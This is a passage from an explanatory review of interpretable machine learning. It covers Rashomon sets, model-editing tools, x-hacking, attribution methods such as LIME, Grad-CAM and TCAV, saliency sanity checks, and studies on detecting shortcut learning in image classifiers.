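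One dataset records whether each of 768 women had diabetes. In the original model, the blood pressure curve jumped upwards at around 60. Suppose a doctor finds this implausible and wants a curve that never rises. The program looks for the model nearest the centre of the ellipsoid that satisfies this condition:

$$\min_{\omega}\ (\omega - \omega_c)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \quad \text{such that} \quad \omega_k \ge \omega_{k+1} \text{ for every step of the blood pressure curve}$$

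If the minimum is no more than 1, the model lies inside the ellipsoid. Zhong and colleagues found such a model in 0.04 seconds. They had set the margin at 1% of the best loss, so removing the jump barely increased the loss. The other curves kept their shape and changed only slightly in size.

More specific requests were less successful. Zhong and colleagues tried raising the step on the left of the jump, and then setting the steps on both sides to the same height. The set contained neither of the requested models, and the closest models in it still had a small jump. Zhong and colleagues invented all these requests, so the example shows what the method can do but not what doctors would ask for.

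When a feature of a curve is easy to remove, there may be little data to show what shape the curve should have there. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of lung function dipped sharply around 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models, and 7,012 had a drop at the same place, but some of the others had a jump upwards. The interval contained only 0.012% of the data, or about three of the 24,508 patients. A doctor can remove the dip with almost no loss of accuracy, but has to rely on medical knowledge to decide what should replace it.

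### TimberTrek and GAM Changer

TimberTrek displays the trees found by TreeFARMS as a sunburst, a chart of concentric rings. The rings show which variables the trees split on, starting with the first split in the middle. Someone who objects to trees that start with a defendant's age can skip that part of the chart, follow a more sensible series of splits outwards and open the trees that use it. One published example contains 1,365 trees for COMPAS.

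GAM Changer shows the curves of a single additive model and lets a person edit them, for example by dragging part of a curve up or down. Zhong and colleagues point out that an edited model may no longer perform well. They suggest using their ellipsoid with the tool to replace each edited model with the nearest one that does.

This would help with the jump in blood pressure but could do harm in the asthma case. The asthma data is misleading, so the model a hospital needs might lie outside the Rashomon set, and moving an edited model back into the set could restore part of the asthma pattern.

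### The argument from many good models

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that a good readable model usually exists for tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as loan defaults or repeat offences, which depend partly on chance. Complex models tend to overfit the noise, so practitioners switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of models performs nearly as well as the best one.

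A geometric argument then leads to even simpler models. Suppose every complex model is within distance $\delta$ of a simple one. If $k$ balls of radius $\delta$ fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model, so the set contains at least $k$ simple models. Rudin and colleagues conclude that algorithms should return all the good models and let users choose, and that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

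Their main example is a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO for predicting whether someone will default on a loan. The last three columns below show how much shuffling one variable's values increases a model's loss. A figure of 1.18 means 18% more loss, and 1.00 means the model doesn't rely on the variable.

| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
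|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by no more than the variation between test sets, about two percentage points, but the models rely on different variables. A single tree with seven leaves was also about 72% accurate. Some of the difference in variables may be superficial, since credit variables overlap and two models can get similar information from different columns.

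The example is good evidence that readable models can match complex ones on this kind of data, but weaker evidence that an expert will find one of them acceptable. All the good models could share a flaw, especially one that improves the score.

### Images, text and long tables

Rudin and colleagues restrict their argument mainly to tabular data. They accept that specialised neural networks are the clear choice for images and text, and they allow exceptions to their default where nobody can build a readable model. They also note that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated rule determines the labels without noise.

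People can understand a decision tree or an additive model only if its variables already mean something to them, so small models would not help much with the photographs of cows and camels. A tree could test whether a particular pixel is darker than some value, and a person could read every test without learning whether the tree recognises cows or grass.

Tables can also be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of the best tree ensemble. They examined only the six most influential terms for each of three patients. This kind of inspection could easily miss a harmful term that matters only to a small group.

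### Can anyone survey a trillion trees?

Rudin and colleagues claim that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well. They cite no experiment for this, and the TimberTrek display they show has 1,365 trees. Viewing the trillion trees for COMPAS at one per second would take more than 30,000 years.

A computer can filter the set instead, for example by keeping only trees in which more previous offences never lower the predicted risk. But the user has to state the condition first, and Zhong and colleagues observe that experts often cannot fully say what they want until they see a model. Filtering therefore works for shortcuts the user already knows about, but somebody still has to look at individual models to notice others, and a filtered set may contain millions. Zhong and colleagues leave a similar question open for additive models, whose variables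 can be divided into intervals in very many ways.

A more recent tool, *VAR* (Iin, 2025), plots each model as a dot whose position shows two properties, such as accuracy on the training and test data, and whose colour shows a third, such as the number of leaves. One plot compares 152 models. On both FICO and COMPAS, some trees with few leaves did as well on test data as larger ones. These plots help a developer compare scores and sizes, but they don't show a tree's splits, so a person would still have to read the trees to find a shortcut.

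Iin asked five experts to choose models with their usual numerical methods and then with VAR. They praised its interactivity and said it saved time, although overlapping dots were a common complaint. These comments suggest only that the tool is usable, because the study did not measure whether the experts chose better models with it. Testing that would require including some models with a known flaw and counting how often people avoid them.

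### Choosing the explanation one wants

The freedom to choose among equally accurate models can also be abused. A bank could pick the one model that seems to reject applicants because of their income, when most of the others appear to reject them for a less acceptable reason. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) call this x-hacking in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, and they measured how much room two automated machine-learning packages leave for it. Such packages train many models and normally recommend the one with the best score.

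The x-hacking score is based on the share of models in the Rashomon set in which each variable is among the $k$ most important. The score is one minus the largest of these shares. A score of 0.6 therefore means that even the most widely used variable is important in only 40% of the good models.

Across 28 datasets, the scores for AutoGluon were mostly close to zero at narrow margins. The scores for H2O, the other package, were higher and varied more, and its models disagreed more often in their predictions. Woźnica and colleagues attribute this to how the packages build models. However, they had to limit H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they measured variable importance differently for some of its models. Both could have contributed to the gap.

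A low score doesn't rule out x-hacking either, because it requires the models to agree on only one variable. Income might be among the most important variables in every good model, while only some of the models also use the applicant's postcode.

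## Showing which parts of an input a model relies on

People can't read a large image network directly, as a doctor can read an additive model, so those choosing between such networks have to rely on separate explanations, usually attribution maps. Four common methods are input gradients, LIME, Grad-CAM and concept tests. This section compares them using one photograph of a cow on grass and a network that has learned to classify images by their background. The numbers in the example are invented.

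### Input gradients

Ross and colleagues used input gradients to train their candidates, but a person can also look at the gradients as a map. For an image $x$ and a class such as "cow", the map shows the gradient of the network's score $S$ for that class:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. If the score for "cow" were five times the greenness of the ground plus the length of the animal's legs, the gradient would be 5 for greenness and 1 for legs, which would make the model's reliance on the background obvious. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only how small changes to that image affect the score. For the cow photograph, the gradient is a noisy map with one number per pixel.

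The gradient can also miss a feature that decided the answer. Once a photograph contains so much grass that the score has levelled off, slightly more or less green makes no difference, so the gradient for the grass is close to zero. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image $b$ to the real one. With $t$ running from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the real one, pixel $i$ gets the score

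$$E_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

Two other variants are meant to produce cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients while working backwards through the network.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only a model's outputs and therefore works on any classifier. For an image, it has four steps:

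1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of super-pixels greyed out, and record the network's output for each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these outputs from which super-pixels are visible. Copies closer to the original count for more.
4. Show the super-pixels with the largest weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

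$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for its visible and greyed-out patches, and $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close the copy is to the original. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, keeps the explanation short by limiting the number of patches it can use.

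Suppose the cow photograph has three patches, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Visible patches | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|
| Cow, grass, sky | 0.95 |
| Grass, sky | 0.85 |
| Cow, sky | 0.25 |
| Cow, grass | 0.95 |
| Sky | 0.15 |

A linear model with a base of 0.15 and weights of 0.10 for the cow, 0.70 for the grass and zero for the sky fits all five rows, so LIME would highlight the grass.

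Linear models rarely fit real networks so neatly. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a network behaves irregularly even near the image, there may be no faithful linear model, although LIME can measure how good the fit is. Patches are also the wrong units for some features. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out one patch at a time will not show that the sepia tone is the reason.

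LIME also works on text, where it removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% held-out accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Grad-CAM

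Grad-CAM, the method Lee and colleagues suggested for choosing between heads, uses a network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate a weight for each feature map and add the maps up:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

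Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of that map on the score. ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only the evidence for the class.

Suppose that, in the cow photograph, one feature map responds to green texture and has a weight of 2.0, while another responds to animal outlines and has a weight of 0.3. If each map is 1 where its pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere, cells on the grass score 2.0 and cells on the cow score 0.3, so the combined map highlights the grass. In VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, which can separate the cow from the grass but not the cow's colour from its shape. Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the combined map by the one from guided backpropagation, and they call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

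They also used Grad-CAM to find a real shortcut. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source, but its test accuracy was 82%. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added images of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the classes the same size, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

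### Concept tests

A map that highlights grass does not show whether the model relies on the grass's colour or its texture, and a person has to look at many such maps to learn how the model recognises cows in general. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that tests whether a concept affects a model's predictions for a whole class. The user defines the concept with examples.

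To test for grass, a user collects pictures of grass and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to some layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C^l$, is the concept vector for grass. TCAV then calculates how the score for class $k$ would change if an image's activations moved slightly in that direction:

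$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the image's activations at the layer, and $h_{l,k}$ turns them into a score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this number is positive. If more "grass" raises the cow score in 180 of 200 cow photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one, so this does not mean that grass accounts for 90% of the decision.

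Any set of pictures yields a vector, but the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried when a network recognised dumbbells. The vector can also pick up incidental features of the examples. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

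In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that a sign of moderate disease also influenced the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor who saw the result said she would like the model to rely less on that sign. But TCAV only tests concepts that people have thought of.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

For the network that identifies cows by their background, a faithful map highlights the grass. Anyone who knows what a cow looks like can then see that the network relies on a shortcut. A map that highlighted the cow would look more plausible but would be false, and a person who trusted it would approve the wrong model.

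Model selection needs faithful explanations because its purpose is to distinguish this network from one that uses the animal rule. A method that highlights the cow for both networks does not help. A person who has only the map can judge whether it is plausible, by comparing it with what they know about cows, but cannot check whether it is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues add that the two goals conflict, since a completely faithful explanation would describe the entire network, which nobody could take in.

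### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular maps depend on the network at all. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

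Adebayo and colleagues tested whether each method's maps changed when they randomised parts of the network. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which is 1 if the pixels keep the same order of importance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The correlation stayed higher, though, when Adebayo and colleagues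 ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, a distinction that many displays omit.

The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero for any network and the digit always stands out. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector would draw the cow's outline in the cow photograph, and a person could easily mistake that for evidence of the animal rule.

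Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its own method change when the model's weights are random, and presents this as evidence that the maps show what the model uses. The change doesn't establish that, because a map could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. In 2022, Adebayo and others studied the separate question of whether methods that pass the tests can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects.

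### Different methods, different maps

Selvaraju and colleagues applied several methods to one photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", with both animals visible. Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer".

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how faithful each method was by covering patches of 2,510 images, measuring how much the network's score changed, and comparing the results with the method's map. The average rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. They conclude that their methods are more faithful, but all three correlations are low. Guided Grad-CAM, which scored highest, also failed the sanity checks, so tests of faithfulness can disagree.

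Kim and colleagues measured how people interpret such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often a random word. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each had relied on the object or the caption. They showed maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to 50 online workers, who rated how important the object and the caption were to the network.

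Workers using the maps identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map indicated the right answer, the other did not. TCAV scores closely matched the estimates, though Kim and colleagues gave TCAV the two concepts to compare.

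Maps can also differ because the models differ. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several types of model on five tabular datasets and explained them with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. With fewer than 128 training examples, the explanations varied widely between models of similar quality, but they converged as the training data grew. Differences between the explanations of candidate models trained on little data may therefore be noise.

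### Small changes to the image

A network's gradient can change abruptly even where its output barely changes. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a gradient of 11 at $x = 0$ and about −9 at $x = 0.00314$, although its value rises by only 0.003 between them. A map based on this gradient would switch from strong evidence for a class to strong evidence against it.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, define a network's fragility around an image $x$ as the bound $\delta$ on how far the gradient can move when the image changes by at most $\epsilon$:

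$$\|\nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_{x'} f(x')\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

They write that $\delta$ is typically extreme even for small image networks trained without regularization. They also cite earlier findings that attribution methods can give opposite scores for two inputs that look identical.

Grad-CAM showed the reverse problem in a test by Selvaraju and colleagues. They made imperceptible changes to the cat-and-dog photograph that led VGG-16 to give "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers present this as robustness, but someone who looked only at the map would not have noticed that the network's answer had changed.

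These failures are unintentional. People can also deliberately make a model produce harmless-looking explanations while it still relies on much the same features.

### Training for better-looking maps

If an unacceptable map shows that a model relies on a shortcut, training the model until its map looks right might seem to fix the problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images where they controlled the shortcut. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, and the task was to recognise the clothing, which came in ten classes. There were three kinds of shortcut:

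- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background whose subject matched the type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image

In three versions of the data, the shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A fourth version had no shortcut. Each dataset had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and in the other the shortcut matched the class 10% of the time, as it would by chance.

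Dembinsky and colleagues trained two networks, a ResNet18 from scratch and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. They added one of four objectives to the usual loss. All four used the known outline of the clothing; two changed the training images, and two changed the network's input gradients. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

| Objective | What training rewards | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Attribution on the clothing |
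|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Correct answers when only the clothing is visible | Clearest gains, for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Undecided answers when the clothing is hidden | Rarely better | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Small gradients outside the clothing | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
| Alignment | Gradients that match the outline of the clothing | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

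The two objectives that acted on the gradients raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Changing the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The ViT started from a stronger baseline and had less room to improve, but its results supported the same conclusions.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut to see which they relied on. The sufficiency objective shifted reliance towards the clothing most reliably, again for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when everything else is removed. Combining all four objectives did not give the sum of their separate benefits.

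The researchers also measured faithfulness by altering the pixels a map ranked highest and checking whether the prediction changed sooner than when they altered the lowest-ranked ones. For ResNet18 with backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods they tried. With squares at the same strength, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and the look of the maps, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. An untreated network's map can be highly faithful because it highlights the square the network relies on.

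The results suggest that people could pick the wrong model if they choose by looking at maps, though nobody in this study made such a choice. A person comparing a network trained with Alignment to one trained with Sufficiency would probably prefer the first for its tidier maps, even though the second would often depend less on the shortcut. Better-looking maps were also most common with input gradients and closely related methods, while the improvement was weaker with LIME, SHAP and covering patches. So if developers use input gradients to train candidates, as in find-another-explanation, a person should not judge those candidates by input gradients alone.

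The images are artificial, and Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each objective by accuracy on the images with random shortcuts. A developer may not have such images. Other ways of training on explanations may also work better. Ghitu and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features throughout a small region around each training image, instead of only at the image itself, and report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods of this kind.

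### Removing or inserting the feature

A suspicious map is a reason to test the network directly. If the map of the cow photograph highlights the grass, one can replace the grass with sand without changing the cow, then put grass under a camel. The network's answer will change both times if it has learned the background rule, but not if it has learned the animal rule.

Over many images, the comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues gives a single number:

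$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

Here $A_{\text{FG}}$ is accuracy on images with only the object and $A_{\text{SC}}$ is accuracy on images with only the shortcut. A network that scores 40% on clothing alone and 90% on coloured squares alone has a $\Phi$ of −50 points, so it clearly relies on the squares, whatever its maps look like.

Editing an image can give misleading results. Cutting out a cow leaves a hole with the cow's outline, so when Dembinsky and colleagues hid the clothing during training, they covered it with a circle. A grey patch may also change the network's answer just because the training images had none, so it helps to cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. A tint is easier to add to a plain image than to remove from a real one. If a network can use either the grass or a fence, removing only the grass may not change its answer.

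The check can also show that a model doesn't need a feature it appears to rely on. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one network was trained on pictures with captions that always named the object. Workers who saw its maps for cabs thought the caption mattered more than the picture, but the network still recognised cabs well when the researchers removed the captions.

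## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named in advance

Replacing the grass under a cow with sand shows whether a network relies on the grass, but someone has to suspect the grass first. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, because people don't know which images to examine or what would count as a warning sign.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanation methods have often succeeded when researchers already knew or suspected the shortcut. They give the example of an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

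### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

They checked that a network had learned the shortcut with a spurious score:

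$$SC = P\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x_c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 100 hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

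They then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of network, using four measures of similarity:

- The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value means that the method can confirm the shortcut.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that the spurious network's map gives no warning.
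- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value means that a person could wrongly reject the normal network.
- A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's map of such an image with the ideal map.

The similarity index they used, SSIM, is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of averages across the three tasks. The columns headed "three methods" cover input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

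| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| CCM | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| FAM | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| FAM-GT | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not given | not given |

The maps could confirm the tag shortcut but not the blur shortcut. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because other values in the appendix, apparently for the same comparison on hand X-rays, range from 0.49 to 0.92.

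False alarms were common. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map resembled the ideal map for the tag (0.76) slightly more than the spurious network's did (0.71). A person comparing the two would have seen the tag highlighted in both maps and had no reason to prefer the normal network.

### Do the numbers show that maps give no warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM values that maps don't reveal a shortcut when the images lack the signal. That conclusion requires the two networks' maps to look alike. But for three of the four methods, the values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely above it on their own scale, so the maps looked rather different. Only guided backpropagation had clearly higher values, and earlier sanity checks had already shown that its maps don't reflect the network's weights.

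The low values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. Gradient maps are noisy, and two normal networks that differ only in their random seed might also score about 0.35. In that case, a person could learn nothing about the shortcut from the low values. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

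Their conclusion is still plausible for a simpler reason. A map of an X-ray that has no tag can't highlight one. At most, the map could look odd in some other way, and a person would have to guess why.

The results for concept tests are easier to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues used as concepts both the planted signals and the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The test detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the spurious and normal networks. Someone who hadn't thought of testing for a tag would therefore have had little evidence of the shortcut, although this result doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

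They also tried ranking the training images by how much each one influenced the network's answer. For an X-ray with a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too, so a person might notice the pattern. But the person first has to choose a tagged X-ray. Another method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and didn't work for stripes or blur.

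### Two hundred people rate the networks

In the same paper, 200 people judged the dog-breed networks. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

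| Explanation shown | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, spurious network | Informed, normal network | Informed, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw concept tests rejected the spurious network. They suspected the right shortcut, and their test measured it directly because it included the shortcut as a named concept.

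Choosing between candidates is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept tests rated the normal network higher than the spurious one, with medians of 4 and 3. However, informed participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious network higher by the same margin. A one-point difference between medians is therefore weak evidence that people can pick the better network.

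### Clustering the maps

A person who looks at maps one at a time may never reach the image that exposes the shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

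SpRAy has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model and divides its output score among the pixels.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which finds groups from the pattern of similarities between maps.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap means that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups.

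They applied it to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One of their two classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image, and the other was a deep network. Both were excellent at recognising horses by the standards of the time. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text near the edge saying where the picture came from. The Fisher vector classifier relied on this tag, while the deep network relied mainly on the horse and rider.

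SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector maps for horses into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

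On this evidence, a person would choose the deep network. But SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of images that weren't square. In aeroplane images, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

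The aeroplane case is the better evidence that SpRAy can discover a shortcut, because nobody was looking for padding. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues did not plant a range of shortcuts and count how many SpRAy found, so we don't know how often it misses one. The method probably works best when a shortcut keeps the same position, since it compares shrunken maps. That would explain why it put upright and wide photographs with the tag into separate groups. A colour tint over the whole picture would be harder to find, as would a shortcut that the maps fail to show.

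### Grouping the errors

Another approach starts from a model's mistakes. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices, which are groups of similar images on which a model does badly. They convert each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then cluster the images using both these numbers and the model's errors. A person looks at each slice and describes what its images have in common.

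The method suits the earlier example of 400 held-out photographs. Someone who saw the background rule's 12 mistakes together, all cows on sand or camels on grass, would probably notice the backgrounds even if they hadn't suspected them. But real algorithms would need more than a dozen mistakes to form reliable groups.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people describe such groups correctly. They used a ResNet-18 that detects objects in everyday photographs, and showed 15 computer science students slices from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, along with random selections of the model's mistakes as a baseline. For each slice, the students saw 20 images and wrote a hypothesis, such as that the model often misses broccoli on pizza.

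The researchers then found new images matching each description and calculated the gap

$$\text{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \text{accuracy on all images of the object} - \text{accuracy on images in group } \Phi$$

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Images per slice that fit the hypothesis |
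|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half of PlaneSpot's hypotheses were wrong. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more reliable than the rest: they were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

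Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms favour examples the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains, and also 30% of trains in snow. An algorithm could still collect 15 snowy trains that the model missed and leave out the many that the model found. A person would see a clear pattern and wrongly blame the snow.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and each gave a different one for 30%. A person should therefore check a hypothesis on new images before using it to reject a candidate.

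Even a correct hypothesis about where a model fails may not identify a shortcut. A model might miss skis in crowded photographs because the skis are hard to see. The experiment had no planted shortcuts, so it measured how well people locate weaknesses but not how often they work out the cause.

### Automated names for suspect features

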